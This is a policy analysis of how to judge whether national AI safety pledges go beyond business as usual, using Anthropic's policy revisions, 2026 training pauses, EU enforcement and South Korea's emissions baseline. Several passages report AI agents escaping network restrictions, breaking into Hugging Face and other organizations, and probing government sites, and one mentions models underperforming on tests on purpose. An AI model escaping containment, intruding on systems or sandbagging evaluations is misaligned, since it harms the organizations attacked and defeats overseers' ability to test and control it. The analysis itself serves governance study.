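A pledge that only writes down existing practice can achieve something if developers might otherwise stop, just as a pledge can protect an institute from cuts. Suppose five developers give official testers access before release, and each has a one-in-ten chance every year of ending that access for good. After five years, about three would still give access. A government pledge to keep all five doing so would add nothing at first, but by the fifth year it would have a depth of about two developers. An analyst who assumed no change would conclude that the pledge added nothing in any year.

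The best argument against dismissing pledges that codify what companies already do is that companies can abandon those practices. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's commitment to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever safety procedures fell behind as perhaps the most notable feature of its scaling policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

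A baseline from 2024 that extended Anthropic's promise unchanged to 2027 would therefore have been too high. The company had given some warning, calling its first commitments a "current best guess" that it expected to revise rapidly, and its board could change them after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, so an analyst has to record which one applied at the base date. The rewrite also added commitments, including regular risk reports and published plans for safety work, so Anthropic's practice did not get worse in every area. An analyst who compared only the number of commitments might have missed that the strictest one had been dropped.

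But the rewrite also weakens the case for writing existing practices into a voluntary pledge, because Anthropic had already done so with this one. At Seoul it promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, yet it still removed the pause commitment from its policy. Whether Anthropic broke its word is arguable, since the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why in public. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary commitments by laboratories the weakest in design, though they are what governs the most capable systems. That is one analyst's judgement, but Anthropic's case supports it. A pledge protects a practice only if it is harder to abandon than the practice, which depends partly on the pledge's legal force.

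Defenders of an empty pledge can also claim that safety practices would soon have collapsed without it. The analyst should ask for evidence from before the pledge, such as earlier cuts to testing or a clause that lets a company drop a promise when its rivals move ahead. Rankings are weak evidence of decline because a company can fall when others improve. Between the Future of Life Institute's reports, for example, xAI fell from fourth to seventh while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

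### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, six months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused some of its training. OpenAI also stopped some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. These pauses are known mainly from the companies' own statements, and any record of them needs to include what stopped as well as for how long.

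| Company | Announced in 2026 | What stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | 31 August | Outside cyber tests, and reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | By 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until more safeguards were in place |

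OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported OpenAI's September pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

A two-week pause makes little difference to a baseline for training compute. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay makes it about 6 percent smaller on any given date, and the developer may catch up. A three-month delay would make it about a third smaller. None of the pauses is good evidence that the trend in compute has changed, since those with a known length were short and covered only part of the companies' work.

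The 2026 pauses matter more for a pledge about how developers respond to accidents. Suppose the United States pledges in May 2027 that its developers will stop training the model involved after a serious security breach. Two companies did something like this in 2026 without a pledge, so an analyst should assume that they might do so again and look for depth in the pledge's specific terms. A required four-week stop, for example, would be two weeks longer than OpenAI's August pause. The two companies' behaviour is only weak evidence of what Google, Meta and xAI would do. The pauses also followed incidents that attracted enormous attention, and a company might react differently to a breach that the public never hears about.

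The analyst also needs to know what prompted each pause, and accounts of the September one conflict. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI's report connected it to an agent that got past network restrictions during training on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents had probed government websites. The baseline for OpenAI's restraint is quite high if a single escape during training was enough to stop work, but lower if it took several incidents and a government's displeasure.

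Anthropic halted outside cyber tests, which had led its models to break into real organizations. Depending on the pledge, this would look like restraint or like a decline in safety work. The halt reduced risk, but a reviewer who counted evaluations would have found that the company's safety practice had worsened.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. All six companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and METR found that each included some form of accountability, though often as an intention. In May 2024, OpenAI had announced a board safety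 committee with the power to delay a release, so the accord's board committee probably added nothing for OpenAI.

The external auditor is more likely to be new. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that the outside reviews companies commissioned were far from independent. On 12 September 2026, seventeen days before the accord, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An analyst with a base date of 28 September would count those promises as existing practice but give them less weight because they were so recent. A base date of 11 September would exclude them. The earlier date is better if the companies already knew that the White House was preparing an accord, but only their correspondence with officials could show that.

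xAI, which the Future of Life Institute gave a failing grade that summer, would probably have to change the most to comply with the accord, but it can ignore the accord without penalty. If the United States pledges in New York next May that its leading developers will have external auditors, the baseline should include the accord. The analyst would have to find out which of the six had hired an auditor by then, and whether the auditor had seen anything beyond what the company chose to show.

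## Pledging what private firms decide

The six companies that signed the White House accord can drop it whenever they like. If the United States presented the accord's contents as its own national pledge, it would be promising decisions that other people make. A sceptic could turn this into a general argument against national pledges on frontier AI:

1. A state can make a meaningful pledge only about things it controls.
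2. A few private firms decide what happens at the frontier of AI.
3. So no state can make a meaningful pledge about what happens there.

The argument is fairly strong for most countries and weak for the few that matter most.

### Does a state need control?

According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, so firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards, release and access. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says in ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* that "commercial and geopolitical interests" largely dictate the speed and direction of AI. Geopolitical interests are mostly those of governments, so on his account states also have some say.

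But "firms decide" can mean either that the state cannot stop them or that it has chosen not to. The American executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of models, as Tanner and colleagues note. American developers therefore decide when to release a model partly because their government has left the decision to them, and Congress could change that. The sceptic's conclusion follows only if firms would go on deciding whatever the state did. That is false of the United States, but close to true of a small country whose citizens use models that foreign companies train abroad.

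A government can reasonably pledge an outcome it does not fully control. No government controls the emissions of every private power station, factory and car, yet governments pledge to cut national emissions and can use taxes, bans and subsidies to do it. A more reasonable condition than full control is that the state has some means of changing the outcome, and that the pledge makes it use those means more than it otherwise would have.

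### Conduct, result and due diligence

International law already has a way to handle pledges about what private actors do. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, gave an advisory opinion on states' duties over climate change. Advisory opinions carry great authority, though they do not bind states as judgments do.

The Court, like Rajamani, treats the duty to pursue a national contribution under the Paris Agreement as an obligation of conduct, so a party must make its best efforts. Preparing, communicating and maintaining the contribution is an obligation of result, so a party that files nothing is in breach. If a country promises a 40 percent emissions cut and achieves 30 percent, the shortfall alone does not put it in breach. The Court would ask whether the country had pursued measures reasonably capable of achieving 40 percent.

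The standard for judging those efforts is due diligence, which requires a state to use the means at its disposal with proper care. The Court says this may include legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement mechanisms, as well as adequate vigilance in making the system work. The standard expressly covers private actors' activities. Quoting the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the Court adds that due diligence is "particularly relevant" where private parties carry out most of the activity, as they do in frontier AI.

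The Court found that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate private companies. Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for what those companies emit, but the Court considered this irrelevant. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a government could not excuse a failure to regulate by saying that a private firm had trained the model. But it would not be at fault for harm a model caused if it had made proper use of the means it had.

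Those means differ between countries, and the Court adjusts the standard accordingly. It cites its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia, where it held that due diligence depends partly on a state's capacity to influence events. Richer and more capable states must do more, but limited means do not excuse undue delay or exempt a state altogether.

The opinion concerns climate treaties and the customary duty to prevent serious environmental harm, so applying it to AI is an analogy. The Court held that parties' contributions must reflect their highest possible ambition and together be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. AI has no agreed equivalent of the 1.5°C limit, so reviewers could not calculate whether the pledges added up to enough.

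A state can also exercise due diligence under a pledge that has no depth. Suppose a country employs 20 inspectors of AI developers and has already budgeted for 30. It then pledges its best efforts to supervise developers and increases its staff to 30. Its conduct may be exemplary, but the pledge has added nothing, because the baseline for an obligation of conduct is the effort the state would have made anyway.

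An obligation of result isn't always more demanding than an obligation of best efforts. "We will pass a testing law by 2028" promises a result, but it is much easier to review than a promise of best efforts, and much more within a state's power to keep than a promise that no model will cause harm.

### The levers

A lever, here, is a legal or financial power that a state can use to change what firms do.

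| Lever | What it can change | How fast | In force in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Whether a firm may train or release a model | Years, because it needs a law and an office | Not in the US; something similar in China |
| Statutory testing and audits | What a firm must check and show to outsiders | Years to legislate, weeks to use | Yes in the EU |
| Export controls on chips | How much computing power other countries can add | Weeks to impose, years to take full effect | Yes in the US |
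| Procurement | The terms for firms that sell to the government | Months, as contracts come up | Yes, though seldom aimed at safety |
| Power and land permits | Where and when a data centre opens | Two years or more for the largest sites | Yes, but for buildings, not models |
| Public ownership | What a public laboratory or computer does | Years, at high cost | On a small scale |

Licensing gives a government the most control over a developer, because the firm needs permission before it acts. China comes closest to it. Since August 2023, companies there have had to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public, although regulators wrote those rules mainly to control unlawful content. The baseline for a Chinese pledge to review models before release should therefore include that system, and the pledge would go beyond the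 baseline if it added tests for dangerous abilities.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties that would go much further. One would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP altogether. GPT-3 exceeded the lower limit in 2020, and Grok 4 used about twenty times the upper one. These limits would require a very large departure from business as usual for the United States, which is probably also why it is unlikely to accept them.

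Testing and audit laws let firms go ahead but require them to show what they have done. States and provinces can pass such laws too. Illinois has an audit law, and an analyst has to include it in the baseline for any federal pledge on audits. In Levin and colleagues' categories, the law counts as adopted until companies have to comply and as implemented afterwards. A federal pledge would then add nothing for developers that Illinois already requires to undergo the same audit, but it could add a good deal for developers the law doesn't cover.

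Export controls affect developers in other countries. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the rules since then. Controls take time to work because the chips a country already has keep running. Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips and would buy another 50,000 each year. If controls stopped every purchase, it would have a third fewer chips than its baseline after one year and 60 percent fewer after three. Smuggling would shrink both gaps.

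Procurement is quicker, but it influences only firms that want government contracts, and a government can use it for or against safety measures. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company that refuses certain military uses on safety grounds could therefore lose business. If the United States pledged to buy only from developers that submit their models for testing, the baseline would include a procurement policy that partly works against that pledge.

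A government that grants power connections and building permits can attach conditions to them, although officials normally consider noise, water and grid capacity rather than which models a firm will train there. Before construction, the firm can still take its money to another country. Once the building stands, the firm would lose a lot by leaving, but it already has its permit. A condition on testing therefore has to be in the permit from the start, so this approach works only for new sites.

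Public ownership gives states direct control over only a small part of AI development. Britain will be able to decide who uses the Edinburgh supercomputer, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which signed the Seoul commitments, is a government research body. But by the UN panel's figure, only about 9 percent of notable models come from outside the private sector.

### Europe's new powers

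The European Union has gone furthest with statutory testing. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and began applying to developers of general-purpose models a year later. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI.

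According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce its "systemic" risks. The Act's threshold for such models is 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and that the Office can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million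 figure applies only to firms with a turnover below €500 million.

The Office used its powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

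The Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the Office had found the companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, which might not begin before January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests.

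Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it applies only to models on the market, and these models were being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who accepts that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. But he argues that the Act applies once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as he says happened with Hugging Face. If the courts disagree, the EU has much less power over unreleased models than over those on the market.

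The EU can already evaluate advanced models, so a new pledge adds something only if it promises more evaluations than the EU would carry out anyway. That baseline may be low, because the Commission calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when talks are not enough. If the Commission would otherwise evaluate four models a year, a pledge to evaluate ten has a depth of six.

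The European case also shows that regulatory powers take time to establish, since enforcement began two years after the Act entered into force. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it grows 25-fold in that time. A state that pledges to regulate frontier models but has no law yet will probably spend most of a short pledge period acquiring the legal power to do so.

### Three kinds of state

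What a country hosts determines which levers are worth pledging. The United Nations panel estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the largest AI clusters and China has 15 percent, which leaves 10 percent for the rest of the world. These shares are by location and exclude clusters that nobody has identified. Notable models are similarly concentrated, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else.

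The United States and China host nearly all frontier developers, so they can use every lever in the table on those firms. When either government says that firms decide, it is describing both a fact and its own policy of letting them decide. Their outcome pledges can have real depth, because each government could act to achieve the outcome.

Other states host data centres or part of the chip supply chain. The panel reports that a single company has at least 80 percent of the world market in each of several steps: ASML in the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in making the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in designing AI chips. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so their governments can influence how fast everyone else's computing power grows, although neither place has a leading AI developer. They can't use that influence to make a particular model safer, so their pledges should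 concern supply, and the baseline should include their existing export controls.

Countries that only host data centres have less influence, because a developer can replace them. If a country houses 5 percent of a firm's chips and threatens to withdraw permits, the firm could lose at most that 5 percent, and it can move the chips.

Most of the UN's 193 members host neither frontier developers nor frontier training runs, so a promise that their frontier models will be safe is as empty as a ceiling on frontier training would be. If 150 countries made that promise, reviewers could report that 150 states had met their safety pledges even though no developer had changed anything. A promise not to host frontier training could still have some depth, because a developer that wants to escape an American cap might one day look for a country with cheap power and no rules. An analyst can estimate that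 depth by multiplying the size of the run by the chance that it would move to the country, which for most countries will be tiny.

These countries do have customers. The article *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that "middle powers" could admit to their markets only AI agents that comply with certain standards. The EU already uses its market this way, since most of the developers it regulates are foreign. This works only if the firm would rather comply than leave. A country that brings in 0.3 percent of a developer's revenue will probably lose access to the product if its rules are expensive to meet. Thirty such countries with the same rules would together bring in 9 percent, which is harder to give up. For each of them, a pledge to adopt common rules with the others is worth more than any promise about frontier models.

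### Rewriting "our frontier models will be safe"

Suppose the United States wants to make this pledge in New York next May. Each word of the pledge needs a definition before an analyst can build a baseline.

In a pledge, "our" can mean developers headquartered in the United States, though there are other possible rules for assigning a training run to a state. "Frontier" can mean any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the baseline no longer includes the reporting requirement.

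"Safe" is the hard term, because evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, which Scholefield and colleagues cite. They also report the view that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability probably does not pose that risk, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Failing such a test has become less reassuring, since the UN panel warns that models may recognize tests and perform worse on purpose. The pledge therefore has to replace "safe" with a duty to test and a power to act on the results.

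It might then say that by the end of 2028, federal law will require American developers to give government testers 30 days with every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and will let the government delay the model's use. Developers would have to hand over each model before using it internally, not just before selling it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a law that applied only at release would not have covered that test.

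The baseline is what would happen in 2029 without the pledge. Suppose American developers finish 20 such models that year. Under voluntary agreements, the government would test 14 of them for an average of 20 days each and could delay none. Suppose also that Congress has a 25 percent chance of passing the same law anyway. The expected number of models tested in the baseline is then 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 20 = 15.5.

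| In 2029 | No law | Law | Expected baseline | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 14 | 20 | 15.5 | 4.5 |
| Total days of testing | 280 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| Models the government could delay | 0 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

Most of the depth in this example comes from the power to delay, which voluntary agreements do not provide. The depth also depends heavily on the forecast of whether Congress will pass a law, and would fall to 1.5 models tested if the chance were 75 percent.

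If one in ten of the extra tests found a serious weakness that the developer would have missed, 4.5 extra tests a year would catch about one such weakness every two years. That might be well worth having, depending on the weakness, but it falls well short of ensuring that the models are safe.

The problem of control also returns in a new form, because the president can't promise that Congress will pass a law. He could promise to submit a bill, and the analyst would ask whether he was going to submit one anyway. Or he could use powers he already has, for example by giving the testing center enough staff to examine all 20 models, if the developers agree, or by refusing to buy from developers that don't. That would bring less depth than a statute, since the next president could reverse it, but it could start within months.

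### What firms know and states don't

All of this assumes that the state can find out what its developers would do. The developers know this best, and they choose much of what others see. The United Nations panel notes that companies largely design their own safety evaluations and that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly receive the test data developers decide to share. Most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up.

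The gap can distort a baseline badly. Suppose the largest American developer plans no run above 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP before the end of 2027, but tells officials that it expects to reach 2 × 10²⁸. The government caps runs at 10²⁸ and believes it has halved the largest run, but the developer could use two thirds more compute than it planned and still comply. The developer has a reason to exaggerate, because a high forecast leads to a loose limit. Officials could compare the claim with the trend and with the size of data centres, but estimates of the trend alone range from 4.9 × 10²⁷ to 4.3 × 10²⁸, so they would have little reason to doubt the claim.

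A state can narrow the gap by legally requiring firms to disclose their plans, and that requirement can itself be a pledge. An American pledge that developers must report planned training runs would go well beyond business as usual, at least now that the 2023 order is no longer in force. The same pledge from the EU would add little, since developers already have to notify the Commission and, according to Mondaq, risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests. But companies revise their plans every few months, so even a truthful answer about a run two years away is only a forecast. Much of what firms report will also be confidential, so foreign reviewers may have to rely on the government's account.

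In its climate opinion, the Court held that due diligence requires states to seek out the scientific information they need to judge a risk, though it may excuse a state that lacks the capacity to obtain that information and act on it. By analogy, a small country with no AI specialists could reasonably plead ignorance of what a foreign developer was planning, but the United States could not, because it has intelligence agencies, a testing center and agreements with five developers.

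### Are outcome pledges worthless?

The case against outcome pledges is that they let a government take credit for good luck and blame companies for bad luck. If no American model causes a disaster by 2030, the government will say it kept its promise, even if it did nothing. If one does, the government will say a private firm made the decision. Reviewers can't tell from either result whether the pledge worked.

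Defenders of such pledges can reply that a government that publicly promises an outcome will come under pressure to acquire the means to deliver it. On the Court's reading, the Paris Agreement works roughly like this, because its duty to pursue measures lets reviewers ask what a country is doing to achieve its contribution. Under an AI scheme with a similar duty, a government that had pledged safe models would have to explain which law, budget or contract was supposed to make them safe.

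The record on AI so far gives this view little support. The EU did acquire strong powers, but the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the Bletchley summit, so the summits' declarations can't be the reason the Act exists. The United States endorsed the Seoul declaration in May 2024, revoked its reporting rules eight months later, and ruled out licensing in 2026. These cases don't settle the matter, since the Seoul declaration imposed no duty to adopt measures and the US held an election between endorsing it and revoking the rules.

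Defenders of such pledges have a better case if the pledge includes a deadline for the government to gain a means of influencing the outcome. A government could promise an outcome for 2032 and a testing law by 2029, so that reviewers could judge in 2029 whether it was serious. For the United States and China, the law is the part that goes beyond business as usual. In a country with no developers, chips or large data centres, a testing law would have no models to test unless it covered foreign models that people there use and enough other countries adopted the same rules.

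## Who writes the baseline and how uncertain it is

A developer can win a looser limit by telling its government to expect larger training runs than it plans. A government that writes its own baseline can likewise mislead foreign reviewers by inflating the forecast. Each unit it adds makes the same cap look like a cut one unit deeper, without the government giving up anything.

A government that inflates its baseline gains even more if it words the pledge as a percentage, because the inflated forecast also loosens the limit. Suppose a country would reach 100 units without the pledge and promises to stay 30 percent below business as usual. With an accurate baseline, its limit is 70. If it sets the baseline at 120, the limit becomes 84, which is only 16 percent below what would have happened. Ministers can announce a 30 percent cut either way. For a pledge to increase something, such as spending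 on safety research, a government gains by setting the baseline too low.

### South Korea's 30 percent

South Korea made a climate pledge of this form. In August 2009 a presidential committee proposed three possible targets for 2020, at 21, 27 or 30 percent below business as usual. Na (2009), in *Korea to Cut Greenhouse Gas Emission by 30%*, reported that these amounted to an 8 percent rise, no change and a 4 percent cut in absolute terms. International Business Times' *South Korea drops weakest 2020 emissions cut target* gives 2005 as the comparison year. The government chose 30 percent that November, just before the Copenhagen climate summit.

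Korea pledged to cut its 2020 emissions to 30 percent below its business-as-usual projection. *Korea Case Study* (2013), by the American environmental group EDF and the emissions-trading association IETA, puts that projection at 813 million tonnes, up from emissions of 608 million in 2009, so the pledge meant a limit of about 569 million. The case study also reports that PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, had a lower baseline, against which the same limit was a cut of only 16 percent. That implies a baseline of about 677 million tonnes, so Korea's was about 20 percent higher.

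The government later changed its projection twice.

| Source of the baseline | Business as usual in 2020 (million tonnes) | Limit after a 30% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's original projection | 813 | 569 |
| Korea's roadmap, January 2014 | 776 | 543 |
| Korea's submission before the Paris summit, June 2015 | 782.5 | 548 |
| PBL, as implied by its 16 percent | about 677 | about 474 |

Eco-Business' *Korea aims for 30 per cent cut in carbon emissions by 2020* reports the 2014 figures. Korea had pledged a percentage cut from projected emissions, so lowering the projection tightened the limit by 26 million tonnes. A government that wanted only an easy target would have kept the old projection.

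Korea then missed its target by a wide margin. In its first progress report to the United Nations, the Republic of Korea (2014) expected emissions to peak that year and fall from 2015. Emissions were 688 million tonnes in 2012, 694 million in 2016 (Republic of Korea, 2019) and 709 million in 2017. Carbon Pulse's *South Korea posts modest 2014 drop in GHG emissions* reports that the government said it was on track, while industry groups lobbied for easier policies and outside analysts saw a growing gap.

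By June 2015 the Korean government was choosing a target for 2030. The four options listed in The Korea Times (2015) ranged from 585 to 726 million tonnes, all above the limit for 2020. The government finally chose a target 37 percent below a new projection of 850.6 million tonnes, or about 536 million, which gave Korea until 2030 to reach roughly the level it had promised for 2020. According to Climate Action Tracker's *South Korea* (2020), the 2030 target replaced the old one in Korean law in 2016. The government never officially withdrew the 2020 pledge but stopped pursuing it.

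Enerdata's *South Korea's greenhouse gas emissions declined* reports that emissions fell by 7.3 percent in 2020, partly because of the pandemic. To meet the limit of 543 million tonnes with a fall of that size, Korea would have had to emit no more than 586 million in 2019. If emissions that year were still at their 2017 level, the 2020 total was about 657 million, or about 114 million above the limit. That total is still 19 percent below Korea's original baseline, but it is 3 percent below PBL's, and the pandemic could account for all of that 3 percent.

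### Did Korea pad its baseline?

The original projection implied growth of about 2.7 percent a year. From 2009 to 2012 emissions grew by almost 5 percent a year, so in 2012 Korea was above the path to 813 million despite its pledge. Emissions had already passed PBL's 2020 figure of 677 million in 2011, although the two may be measured slightly differently. Growth then slowed to about 0.6 percent a year. To get from 709 million in 2017 to 813 million in 2020, emissions would have needed to grow by 4.7 percent a year. Unless Korea's climate policies were preventing an enormous amount of emissions, 813 million was too high. PBL's figure was probably too low.

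In 2012 Korea set reduction targets for large companies, measured against their projected emissions. Together the companies cut 21.3 million tonnes, 2.7 times the target, in a year when national emissions rose by 0.4 percent. Such a wide margin also suggests that the projections were too high.

None of this proves bad faith. The Korean economy grew by 6.5 percent in 2010 and by about 3 percent annually later in the decade, and an official who sincerely expected the earlier pace to last would have overestimated emissions. Reviewers usually can't prove a motive, so it makes more sense to ask who wrote the forecast and who was allowed to challenge it.

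For the 2030 target, the Republic of Korea told the UN that state research institutes had done the modelling for a task force chaired by the Prime Minister's Office. Experts put forward by business and civil society then reviewed the results. The international check was weaker. UNFCCC's *Summary report on the technical analysis of the first biennial update report* (2016) records that six experts examined Korea's 2014 report under rules that kept them from discussing whether Korea's actions were appropriate. They noticed that the report omitted the methods and assumptions behind the business-as-usual scenario. Korea gave a concise account when asked, and the experts suggested including it next time.

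In December 2020 Korea replaced its target of 37 percent below business as usual in 2030 with a promise to emit 24.4 percent less in 2030 than in 2017. The Republic of Korea's *Submission under the Paris Agreement* (2020) rightly calls this kind of target "more predictable and transparent". But as Climate Action Tracker's *South Korea* (2021) points out, the level for 2030 did not change. Both targets meant emissions of about 536 million tonnes.

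### Padding an AI baseline

A government could inflate a compute baseline by choosing a high growth estimate from those already published. Suppose the United States forecasts that its largest training run will reach 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027, assuming fivefold growth a year, which is a respectable published estimate. It then pledges to stay 60 percent below that forecast, a limit of about 1.1 × 10²⁸. If compute would really have grown fourfold a year, the pledge cuts the largest run by about 30 percent. If it would have grown threefold, the limit is about 40 percent above the largest run developers would have trained without the pledge. Ministers who want their country to lead in AI may also like a high forecast regardless of its effect on the pledge, and believe it.

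For safety practice, the equivalent is to exaggerate how little companies would do if left alone. Suppose ten developers give official testers access to their models, and a government pledges that all ten will still do so in three years. If it claims that each developer would otherwise have a 30 percent chance of ending access each year, about 3.4 of the ten would still give access, and the pledge would have a depth of 6.6 developers. If the true chance is 5 percent, about 8.6 would still give access, and the depth is 1.4. A government can cite a real example to support the higher figure, such as Anthropic dropping its pause commitment. Reviewers should ask how many developers ended access in the previous three years, since at 30 percent a year most would have.

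### Who else could write it

The people who know most about a country's AI plans tend to have the strongest interest in the result.

| Author | Access to data | Independence | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Best, since it can demand plans from firms | Low | South Korea's projection for 2020 was probably too high |
| International secretariat | What states submit | Independent of any one state, but works for all of them | In the UN climate review, could ask Korea for its methods but not judge its policies |
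| Scientific panel | Research, and test data that firms choose to share | Fairly high, depending on who appoints it | The UN's AI panel has published a preliminary report but no national baselines |
| Data groups such as Epoch AI | Satellite images, permits, company statements | High, depending on who funds them | Good estimates up to early 2025, few for closed models since |
| Forecasters | Public information | High | Too slow on recent AI progress |

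An outside author may also have a stake in the baseline. A campaign group, for example, may prefer a low baseline for a cap because it makes the government look idle. PBL had no obvious stake in Korea's target, but its baseline was probably wrong too.

It makes sense to split the work. A scientific panel could fix the method, including the list of models and the base date, before any state files a pledge, so that nobody chooses them after seeing the results. The state would then supply the data and its own projection, an outside group would make a second projection by the same method, and the secretariat would publish both. Korea had two baselines by 2012, but nothing in the UN process required the reviewers to compare them.

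Reviewers can also test an author's forecasts for the years before a pledge starts to constrain developers. If compute grows fivefold a year, a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP constrains nobody until about May 2027, so the pledge should have almost no effect on compute at the end of 2026. By then, fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 gives about 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and threefold growth gives about 2.5 × 10²⁷. These forecasts differ by a factor of about two, which is roughly the average error when analysts infer compute from test scores, so the check will work only if developers disclose how much compute their training runs used.

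### The forecasters' record

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments). FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published in 2026, reports their forecasts of AI performance on a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, newer results led FRI to conclude that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

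One programming test is narrow evidence, and an expert who underestimates how fast test scores will rise may still be right about compute. But the test is a reason to raise the upper end of any range built from expert forecasts. Forecasts that are too low make a cap look like a smaller cut from the baseline, whereas a government has an interest in making its cap look like a larger one. Averaging expert forecasts with the government's baseline would cancel the errors only by luck.

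The experts also expect much slower progress than the people who run AI companies. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of company leaders' warnings that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is imminent. A ministry could therefore make the same cap look demanding by using the executives' forecasts as its baseline, or undemanding by using the panel's. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to repeat its questions, which should show whether the experts' forecasts are moving closer to the executives'. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the first wave to repeat a question from its first survey, held in the summer of 2025.

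The meaning of a survey result also depends on the wording of the question. FRI at first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the experts had instead been asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who is certain that 23 percent of panellists will choose it gives the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that all of them will. According to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), FRI then corrected the wording in its report. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published by Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, argues that FRI's February 2026 report differs greatly from its summary. Anyone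 who takes a baseline from a survey should read the question and the full spread of answers, not just the headline median.

Murphy and colleagues also found that about half the variation in forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. An analyst who plots only the experts' central estimates leaves out their individual uncertainty. If variation here means variance, the resulting range is about 30 percent too narrow.

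### A range instead of a line

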